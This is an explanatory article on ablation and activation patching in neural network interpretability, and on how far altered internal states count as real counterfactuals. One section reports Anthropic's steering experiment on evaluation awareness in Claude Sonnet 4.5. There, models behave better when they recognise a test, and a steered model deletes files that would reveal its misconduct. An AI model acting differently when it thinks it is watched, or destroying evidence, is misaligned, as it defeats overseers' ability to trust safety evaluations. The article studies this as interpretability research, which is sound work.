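# Off-distribution ablations and whether altered network states are legitimate counterfactuals

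## How activations are replaced in an ablation or patching experiment

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. They run the network, overwrite the numbers that one part has computed, and let the rest of the computation finish. If the output changes, they infer that the part helped cause the original output. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform.

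The inference rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the part had computed something else. But overwriting activations often leaves the network with a combination of internal values that no real input produces, which researchers call an off-distribution state. The network still returns an output, but it is unclear how much that output shows about how the network normally works. Much depends on the replacement values the researcher chooses.

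### The forward pass of a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. Computing these scores once from a text is called a forward pass.

The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many of these experiments use, the vector has 768 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at each token position. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. If h is the stream at one position and l numbers the layers, then

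h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a later component has access to an earlier one's result only through the sum.

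Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. It takes a vector from each of those positions, mixes the vectors according to the weights, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the residual stream. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can replace the output of one and leave the outputs of the other eleven unchanged.

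After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio between their probabilities. An activation is the vector that some part of the network computes. A component is the part the researcher chooses to test, which can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a single direction in activation space.

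### One experiment on the IOI prompt

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a competent model should continue with "John", the name not repeated in the second clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated prompts for it from 15 sentence templates. They measured the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably lower because the correct name had to score above every other word in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

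Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) contributes to the answer. This head is a good candidate because Wang and colleagues classed it as a name mover head, which attends from the last token to the indirect object and copies the name towards the output. The procedure below follows *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

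The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", which has the same length and differs in one word, but whose correct continuation is "Mary". The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores the vector that the head adds to the stream at the last token. The network then runs on the clean prompt as usual until the head in layer 9 produces its output, which the researcher replaces with the stored vector. Layers 10 and 11 compute on the altered sum without further intervention. The researcher compares the resulting logit difference with the value from the untouched clean run, then repeats the procedure for other heads.

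Suppose the head's output is a single number, 6 when the indirect object is the second name in the sentence and 4 when it is the first. Later layers turn an output a into a contribution of 2 × (a − 5) to the logit difference, and the rest of the network adds 1.5 on the clean prompt. The logit difference on the clean run is then 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Patching in the corrupted value of 4 changes the head's contribution to −2 and lowers the logit difference to −0.5. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, express such a drop as a fraction of the clean value, where 0% means no change and anything above 100% means that the wrong name now scores higher. The drop in this example is 4 out of 3.5, or 114%.

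One reason to measure logits rather than probabilities is that the logit difference is, to a good approximation, the sum of contributions from the vectors that components add to the stream. Probabilities don't add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking a difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only detect that a name should come next.

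### What the researcher writes in

An activation can be replaced with values other than the one from a matched prompt. Here a(x) is the component's activation on the current prompt x. The table lists the usual choices and what each does to the invented head if half the prompts in the dataset give 6 and half give 4.

| Replacement | New value of the activation | Value for the invented head | Logit difference |
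|---|---|---|---|
| None | a(x) | 6 | 3.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Mean ablation | average of a(x′) over a dataset | 5 | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), with x′ a random other prompt | 6 or 4 | 3.5 or −0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε a random draw from a bell curve around zero | 6 + ε | 3.5 + 2ε |
| Activation patching | a(x*), with x* the matched prompt | 4 | −0.5 |

Zero has no special status inside a network, even though zero ablation looks like plain removal. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value and note that later components might rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. The invented head has this problem. Later layers subtract 5 whatever the head does, so setting its output to zero pushes the logit difference far below anything a real prompt would give. Zero ablation gave noisy results in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and they used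 the mean instead.

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset determines what is removed. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every prompt and helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

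Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) brought Gaussian noise into use in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added it to the initial vectors of the words that name a subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise had three times the standard deviation of such vectors. With this method, researchers don't need to find a second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to recover the right answer.

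*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classifies zero, mean and resample ablation as total ablation, because the new value is statistically independent of the current prompt and the component no longer carries any information about it. The paper proposes another form of total ablation, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant damages the output least. Adding noise or patching from a matched prompt leaves some information in place. For example, the two sentences about Mary and John differ by only one word, so a patched head still carries what they have in common.

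For activation patching this is an advantage. The patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, so what the experiment can find depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Replacing the second "Mary" in "Mary and John … Mary" with "John" changes both the answer and its place in the sentence. Swapping the names throughout, to "John and Mary … John", changes the answer but leaves it in second place, so the experiment can trace the name separately from its position. In "Mary and John … Alice" no name repeats, so patching identifies components that respond to repetition itself. None of the three would reveal a component that detects English text, even one the model relies on heavily, because both prompts are in English.

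### Noising and denoising

The experiment on head 9 put a corrupted value into a clean run, which is called noising. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, inserts a value from the clean run and checks whether the clean behaviour returns. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Meng and colleagues used denoising. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one clean state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

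If the rest of the network contributes −1.5 on the corrupted prompt, that run gives −3.5, and inserting the invented head's clean value of 6 raises it to 0.5. Noising and denoising both change the output by 4 points because the contributions add up. Real components often combine in other ways, and noising and denoising can then lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two small logical circuits.

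Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour appears only if both output 1 (A AND B). Noising A in the clean run sets A to 0 while B stays at 1, so the behaviour disappears. The same happens when B is noised, so noising identifies both components. Denoising A in the corrupted run sets A to 1 while B stays at 0, so the behaviour does not appear, and denoising B fails in the same way. A researcher who only denoised, one component at a time, would conclude that neither mattered.

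If the behaviour instead appears when at least one of the two components is 1 (A OR B), noising A alone changes nothing because B is still 1, and the same is true in reverse. Noising one component at a time therefore fails to identify either, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads duplicate each other's work.

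"Necessary" and "sufficient" therefore have narrower meanings here than in ordinary use. Noising shows what the behaviour needs when everything else is clean, and denoising shows what is enough when everything else is corrupted. Denoising a component also restores the effects of earlier components on it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to recover "Prize", even though the head is equally part of the mechanism, because that output already reflects what the head did.

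Denoising has another weakness when the measure is the logit difference. The corrupted run starts at −3.5, with "Mary" well ahead. A patch that breaks the model, so that it scores all words about equally, moves the difference to around 0. That is halfway to a full recovery, even though the patch restores no information about John. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

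### Patching one direction of an activation

A head's output may carry several pieces of information at once, and replacing the whole vector replaces them all. Researchers can narrow the intervention to a single direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let p be the projection of an activation on v, that is, how far the activation extends along it. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, the researcher computes

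new activation = act(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) × v

which gives the activation its value from A along v and leaves every perpendicular direction as it was on B. The same operation works for a subspace of several directions.

The difficulty is to find v, since a network need not store one concept per neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

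h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Does h1 store the first input? On the inputs (0, 1) the neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94), and on (1, 1) they hold (0.60, 1.28). If h1 stored the first input, then moving its value from the second case into the first should make the network answer "true". The patched sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". But along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) the two activations have projections 0 and 1. Patching along v gives (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true". The first input is there, spread over both neurons.

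In a large network, researchers can't read the direction off the weights like this, so distributed alignment search (DAS), a method proposed by Geiger and colleagues, learns it. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a simple program with a named intermediate variable, such as "is the first input true?", and uses the program to predict the output when that variable takes its value from another input. DAS then rotates the activation into a new set of axes, replaces the values on the chosen axes with those from the other input, rotates back and compares the network's output with the prediction. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train networks, adjusts the rotation until the two agree as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) therefore treats DAS as activation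 patching on transformed axes.

Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to the indirect object identification (IOI) task to find a direction that encodes whether the indirect object comes first or second. They patched between prompts and trained the direction to lower the logit difference when the two prompts had the names in opposite order, and to raise it when the order was the same. The search uses only the model's outputs and makes no assumption about its internal workings, so it can return any direction that changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, whatever the reason.

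A network returns an output for any vector a researcher inserts. In the invented example, the logit difference is −8.5 after zero ablation of the head, 1.5 after mean ablation and −0.5 after a patch from the matched prompt. The network computes all three correctly from altered states, but the procedure doesn't establish which replacement is better or which state shows what would have happened otherwise.

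## What a counterfactual about a network asserts

According to one argument, researchers need not choose between replacements at all. On this view −8.5, 1.5 and −0.5 are correct answers to three different questions, and any ablation is legitimate as long as the researcher is clear about which question it answers. The argument has three premises:

1. Every step of a network is a known function. A researcher who has the weights can write down exactly how each component computes its output.
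2. Each of these functions returns a result for any numbers it receives, whether or not a real prompt would ever supply them.
3. The statement "if the head had output 0, the logit difference would have been −8.5" asserts only what the later steps compute once the head's output is 0.

It follows that every replacement has exactly one correct answer, and that running the altered network finds it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a theory of what counterfactuals mean, and it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) restates his definitions. A structural causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and inner variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and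 leaves every other function unchanged. "Y would have been y, had X been x" is true if the altered model, with the same background values, gives Y = y.

A forward pass fits this definition well. The prompt is the background, the activations and logits are the inner variables, and the weights fix the functions. For the invented head, with r as the contribution of the rest of the network and D as the logit difference, the model is

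a := 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on the corrupted prompt

r := 1.5 on the clean prompt, −1.5 on the corrupted prompt

D := 2 × (a − 5) + r

Zero ablation, do(a = 0), replaces the first line with a := 0, so on the clean prompt D = −10 + 1.5 = −8.5. In most sciences, researchers can't do this calculation because it requires full knowledge of the functions, which is hard to obtain, as von Kügelgen and colleagues note. Researchers who study networks have that knowledge from the start.

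Critics can accept all of this and still object to using zero ablation to measure a head's contribution. Suppose a second network is identical to the first except that its later layers treat any value of a below 4 as 4 and any value above 6 as 6. On both prompts, the two networks compute the same values for a, r and D. After zero ablation, the first gives −8.5 and the second gives −0.5. Both results are correct, but a researcher who used them to measure how much the head contributed on the clean prompt would report 12 for the first network and 4 for the second.

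The three premises support a conclusion about the altered network. To explain how the unaltered network produced its output, the researcher needs a fourth premise, that the later layers handle the replacement value the same way as the values they normally receive. In the second network, this premise holds for a replacement value of 4 but not for 0. The difference between the two networks would matter to someone who expected strange inputs, but it played no part in the answer to this prompt.

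Critics want to know something closer to what philosophers call the actual cause of an outcome, which Halpern and Pearl define using the same kind of model. But even before we ask about actual causes, "had this activation been different" can mean at least three things.

### The value is set and its causes stay the same

On Pearl's reading, the activation changes and everything upstream of it stays the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward calls Pearl's operation a setting intervention, because it doesn't restrict when a variable may take a new value or require that anything could cause the change. He contrasts it with a stricter notion, under which X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible in some substantial sense.

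Woodward doesn't require an intervention to be physically possible, so the stricter notion doesn't necessarily exclude zero ablation, even though no prompt makes the head output 0. He suggests asking whether we can use a well-grounded theory to describe the intervention coherently and determine what would happen. Ablation appears to pass this test easily, because a researcher can describe the change to the network in one line of code and compute the result.

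Woodward also gives four conditions that a manipulation I must meet before it can show that X causes Y:

- I alone determines the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route bypassing X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

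The second condition deals with cases like the placebo effect. If patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, even though the drug in it does nothing, giving the pill is a poor test of the drug.

Zero ablation of a head meets all four conditions if X is the vector the head outputs. The code fixes that vector, writes nothing else, uses the same value for every prompt and leaves the other heads in the layer untouched. But researchers often describe the experiment as removing the information they take the vector to represent, such as which name is repeated. If X is that information, the ablation can violate the second condition, because overwriting the vector also changes whatever else it carries, and those changes can affect the output without going through X.

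The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar reading from a different starting point in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He borrows an example about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right in a suitable context, but people ordinarily hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

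If the laws of nature are deterministic, a different present with the same past requires a violation of those laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. He imagines that Nixon presses the nuclear button because a few extra neurons fire in his brain, and that events then follow the laws again. Lewis ranks the possible histories in which Nixon presses it first by how well they avoid large, widespread miracles, then by how large a region exactly matches actual events, and only then by how well they avoid small miracles. Overwriting one head's output does well by these standards, because it breaks one function in one place, every earlier layer matches the real run exactly, and every later layer follows its usual rule.

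Ablation departs from Lewis's account in one respect. Lewis considers a match lying a foot from the striking surface and asks what would have happened if someone had struck it then. The match would surely not have travelled a foot in no time, so he allows a short transition period in which the immediate past also changes, leading up to the supposed event in an orderly way. Ablation has no such period, and the head's output jumps from 6 to 0 while everything that feeds into the head stays the same. Pearl's operation permits the jump, but an orderly lead-up would arguably mean changing some earlier activations as well, or even the prompt.

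Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's ranking fails to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes. This objection matters less for networks, because the order of the layers already determines which activations depend on which.

### The input was different too

In the second conclusion about Jim and Jack, the laws stay the same and the past is different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formally define this reasoning and call the result a backtracking counterfactual. The functions stay the same in the imagined case, and the background variables change to account for the difference.

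Their example has three inner variables and three background variables, here called p, q and s:

X := p

Y := X + q

Z := X + Y + s

Suppose an observer finds X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The background values must then be p = 1, q = 1 and s = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? On Pearl's reading, X stays at 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On the backtracking reading, the background values must have been different. If only q differed, it was 2, and Z is again 3. If only p differed, it was 2, so X was also 2 and Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If p and q were both 1.5, Z was 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among these by adding a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, given the actual one. When p and q are equally likely to have differed, 3.5 is the most probable answer.

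In the IOI example, "had the head output 4" then means that the prompt was one on which the head outputs 4. The head does so on the corrupted prompt, where the logit difference is −3.5. Setting the head to 4 on the clean prompt gives −0.5, because the rest of the network still contributes 1.5 rather than −1.5. If other prompts also make the head output 4, the researcher must decide which is closest to the clean one, just as von Kügelgen and colleagues had to choose between changing p and changing q.

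Lewis set this reading aside for a practical reason. If the laws hold without exception, a different present requires a past that differs all the way back, and people know far too little to work out what that past would contain. This problem largely disappears with a network, because the past of a forward pass is a single prompt and the researcher can run as many other prompts as needed.

A backtracking counterfactual may have no answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the case Y := X, where no background makes Y differ from X. Similarly, no prompt in the example makes the head output 0 or 5, so zero and mean ablation don't correspond to any backtracking counterfactual. A critic of unnatural replacements may welcome this, because the backtracking reading never considers a state that the network can't reach by itself.

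Under this restriction, however, counterfactuals can't always show which parts of a network affect its output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models that give the same values for every background also give the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their functions differ. Suppose two heads each output 1 when a name is repeated and 0 when none is, and the later layers use only the first head. "Had the second head output 0" then means that the prompt had no repeated name, and the output changes accordingly. The same is true of the first head, so backtracking can't show which of them the network uses. Setting the second head to 0 on a prompt with a repeated name shows that the network uses the first, because the output stays the same. But no prompt produces the resulting state, in which the first head outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

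Probably the best argument for allowing unnatural states is that a researcher can separate a cause from something that always accompanies it only by changing one without the other. Projecting altered activations back onto natural ones, as some have proposed, risks restoring the correlation.

The two readings may serve different purposes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote Woodward's view that backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is how the past must have differed, while the other reading suits questions about what causes what. They also cite experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which most people did not backtrack when asked directly about the effects of an imagined event, but were more likely to when asked to think about its causes.

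### One value comes from a second input

In activation patching, the network runs on one prompt but the head's value comes from another. Statisticians have a notation for such combinations from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. If a is the treatment, a′ the alternative and M the intermediate variable, then Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome under treatment a with M at the value it would have had under a′. This is a nested counterfactual because it contains a second counterfactual about M. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) applies the notation to transformers, with the clean prompt as a, the corrupted prompt as a′ and the patched component as M.

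*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A patient might take aspirin only when treated, and benefit from the drug only when there is aspirin in the body. If a doctor fixes this patient's aspirin at some dose above zero, the drug determines whether the patient recovers. Pearl calls this a controlled effect, because someone chose the dose. If the aspirin instead stays at the patient's untreated level, which is zero, the drug makes no difference. Pearl calls an effect measured this way natural, because the patient's own behaviour determines the dose.

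A controlled effect is useful to someone who intends to prescribe a dose, while a natural effect is useful for attribution, that is, for finding out whether a recovery was due to the drug itself or to the aspirin taken with it. Zero ablation resembles the controlled effect because the researcher picks the value, and activation patching resembles the natural effect because the network computes the value on another prompt. Critics of ablation want attribution, so this distinction favours patching.

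But "natural" describes only the value of M, and that value may never occur in combination with everything else. The patient in the example is never both treated and without aspirin. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such outcomes cross-world counterfactuals, because they combine what happens under one treatment with what would have happened under another. Pearl points out that measuring them in medicine would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. A network can run on both prompts from the same initial condition, so the measurement is easy, but the combined state still doesn't occur in either run.

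For the invented head, the three readings give these logit differences on the clean prompt:

| Meaning of "had the head's output been different" | Output of 4 | Output of 5 | Output of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is set and its causes stay the same | −0.5 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| The input was different too | −3.5 | No such prompt | No such prompt |
| The value comes from a second input | −0.5 | No such prompt | No such prompt |

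Setting a value and taking it from a second input give the same result whenever both are defined, because researchers compute the nested counterfactual by setting the value. The nested version only restricts them to values that some input produces. Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the same restriction when they decline to compute mediation effects from mean ablation, because no input produces the mean activation. However, the nested version doesn't restrict how values are combined. The result of −0.5 comes from a head output of 4 and a contribution of 1.5 from the rest of the network, which don't occur together on either prompt.

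Pearl still sees a reason to care about such mixtures, because the nested counterfactual predicts what a redesigned drug would do. If a drug company removed the side effect that causes headaches, patients on the new drug would take only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated, which is the mixed case. An equivalent for a network is harder to find. Changing the prompt won't produce the mixture, because the residual stream also carries the clean prompt's information past the patched head. Someone would have to rebuild the network so that this one head received different input. The counterfactual then describes how a modified network would behave, and whether it also explains the original depends on how the later layers treat the mixture.

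### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers face a practical version of this problem when they test whether a model behaves well. A typical test tempts the model to misbehave, for example by letting it delete incriminating files while nobody is watching. Models sometimes say in their answers that the situation looks like a test, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Developers therefore want to know what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

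Anthropic tried to find out by changing the model's activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes the experiment. The researchers collected 14 directions in activation space that might represent the idea of a test or something similar. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions that people can often label. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". For the other four, the researchers ran the model on pairs of contrasting texts and subtracted one activation from the other. In one pair, the first text described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user.

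They then shifted the model's activations away from one direction at a time, at every token. If h is the activation, v the direction and c the strength, the new activation is

h′ = h − c × v

This technique, called steering, differs from ablation because it shifts the activation by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. For the ten autoencoder directions, the researchers made the length of each shift a constant multiple of the average length of the residual stream at that layer. They scaled the four contrast directions by a common coefficient, so those shifts varied in length. They chose the strengths ad hoc, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't badly degrade the model, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers.

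The table shows the results on three sets of tests. A misaligned action is one that Anthropic counted as misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

| Test | Unaltered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged opportunities, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
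| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the staged opportunities, steering away from any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Only some of these interventions led to misconduct, most of them in 1% to 5% of cases. Even the highest misconduct rate was below the roughly 11% that Anthropic measured for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. The older model's rate on research sabotage was over 40%.

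As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder directions with shifts of the same length. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misconduct, which is good evidence that the size of the shift alone doesn't cause misconduct. The control is a better match for the autoencoder directions than for the contrast directions, whose shifts had other lengths.

Anthropic also steered the model during longer simulated conversations, using 50 prompts and a lower steering strength because the model degraded more easily there. Several directions again made it mention testing less and behave worse, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random directions. Most of the bad behaviour was compliance with harmful instructions. The model did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

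On Pearl's reading, the experiment shows that if these activations had been lower by this amount, with the prompt unchanged, the model would have misbehaved on up to 9 of the 100 prompts. What the model would have done if it had taken the situation for real is a backtracking counterfactual, since a model would normally do so because the situation looked real. The steered runs don't establish this, because the prompt still contained every clue that it was staged and the rest of the activation still reflected those clues.

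Anthropic's steering is also not a nested counterfactual. Anthropic chose the steering strength by its effect on behaviour, so nothing in the procedure ensures that the steered value is one the model reaches with real users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation along the testing direction is 3 on staged prompts and between 0 and 1 in ordinary use. Subtracting 2 gives 1, which is within the ordinary range, but subtracting 5 gives −2, a value that never occurs on real text.

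In one of Anthropic's examples, the unaltered model refused to delete files that would reveal its misconduct. After the researchers steered it away from the direction for testing, it worked through some routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that misconduct without such discussion is unusual in unsteered runs. The model might have entered a mode in which it takes every available action, or the steering might have impaired its reasoning. Either way, the run would be a poor guide to what the model does when it believes a situation is real.

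Anthropic also raises the possibility that a direction might combine awareness of testing with something like ethical restraint. Steering away from it would then weaken both, which would violate Woodward's second condition. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting texts nor the labels of the autoencoder directions refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule the possibility out. The random directions don't help rule it out either, since they weren't chosen for any connection with testing.

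Some of the evidence comes from activations the model reached without intervention, so it avoids the problems with steering. Anthropic drew 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, ten for each staged prompt, and checked whether the natural activity of four autoencoder directions predicted misconduct. Among answers that didn't mention a test, this activity predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that this evidence is weak, and a correlation can't show that the directions caused the difference.

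Together the results make it likely that awareness of testing accounts for some of the model's good behaviour on staged prompts. They don't give the rate of misconduct in real use, which could be higher than 9% because many clues to the test remained, or lower because the steering may itself have damaged the model. Anthropic concludes that confidence about real-world behaviour would require observing the model in fully realistic scenarios, which means changing the input.

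Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though awareness of testing has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Researchers could in principle intervene less arbitrarily by recording the relevant activations during real use and patching them into staged prompts. The patched values would be ones the model reaches on its own, but the rest of the network would still be processing a test.

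## When an internal state is off-distribution

Patching activations from real use into a staged test can put the network in an off-distribution state, depending on how much of the network we look at and which inputs we treat as normal.

Whether an internal state is off-distribution depends on a chosen set of reference inputs. The researcher runs the unaltered network on these inputs and records the vector h at the place of interest, which may be one head's output, the residual stream at one token, or every activation in the network. The values of h and their frequencies form the natural distribution, and the set of values that can occur is its support, S. A state is off-distribution if it lies outside S.

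Satchel Grant and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. An intervention is usually meant to make the network treat its input as a member of some class, such as prompts whose answer is "John". They call the altered state divergent if it lies outside the support for that class. If a patch meant to produce a "John" state instead produces one typical of "Mary", that state is divergent, even though the network often reaches it.

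### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Consider a network that computes two numbers, h1 and h2, and returns

output = h1 − h2 + 10 × ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Only two states occur naturally, (1, 0) and (0, 1), on two equally common inputs. In both, h1 + h2 is 1, so the ReLU term is 0 and the outputs are 1 and −1.

Zero ablation of both numbers gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. Mean ablation gives (0.5, 0.5), and the output is again 0. But if the researcher runs the first input and patches in h2 from the second, the state becomes (1, 1). The sum is 2, the ReLU returns 0.5, and the output is 5. Without intervention, the network never produces an output near 5, although h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 each occur on half of the inputs.

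A marginal distribution describes one variable by itself, and a joint distribution describes several together. Here h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 each have a marginal probability of 1/2, but their joint probability is 0. The patched state therefore combines values that occur naturally but never together, and so does (0, 0). The mean state is unnatural even in its individual values, because neither h1 nor h2 is ever 0.5.

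An unnatural combination can also produce exactly the output a researcher hoped for. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes

y = h1 − h2 + h3/2 + h4/2

and chooses between two classes by the sign of y. On every natural input h1 equals h2, so the two cancel and the class depends only on h3 and h4. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Patching h2 from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. It looks as though h2 encodes the class, when all the patch has done is break the cancellation. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but inspecting h2 alone would never reveal it.

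Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created a similar situation in real language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They added a computation that is inactive on their test prompts but changes the activity of 128 existing neurons when an intervention triggers it. They kept each neuron's activity between its 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles on those prompts. Checking any single neuron would reveal nothing wrong, because only the combination is unnatural.

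### Rare states and the choice of reference inputs

No input produces (1, 1) in the two-number network, so that state is impossible. A state that one input in a million produces is rare but possible, and an intervention that reaches it shows something the unaltered network can do. It is hard to tell rare states from impossible ones by sampling inputs. If a state occurs on one input in 1,000, the chance that none of 1,000 random inputs produces it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

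The strict definition also has the opposite problem of counting almost any altered state as off-distribution. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so it can reach only finitely many activation vectors. Almost any altered vector will differ from all of them in some decimal place. In practice, researchers therefore treat "off-distribution" as a matter of degree. They measure how far an altered state lies from natural ones and compare this with how far natural states lie from each other.

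Whether a state is off-distribution also depends on the reference inputs. If the reference is a single prompt, the natural distribution contains only one state, so any ablation that changes the state moves it off-distribution. A set of IOI prompts allows more states, and general text allows still more. In the two-number network, the patched state (1, 1) is unnatural relative to the original two inputs, but it would be natural if the reference included a third input that produced it.

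For a claim about how a model answers IOI prompts, task prompts seem the better reference. A later layer might respond to a state that occurs only when the model reads computer code, but that response plays no part in choosing between "John" and "Mary". But a few sentence templates may leave out states that are ordinary when the same task is worded differently. Liu and Chen estimated natural ranges on the same templated prompts they intervened on, and they acknowledge that separate prompts would have been a stricter reference.

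Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that the reference values used in an ablation can change its result. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with another type of layer. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its average over 256 images, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from a scrambled change of the same size. They recomputed the averages when they raised the image resolution from 224 to 384 pixels. The real ablations then reduced accuracy by 0.23 percentage points more than the scrambled changes did. They would have missed this difference if they had used the old averages.

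### The patched site and the layers after it

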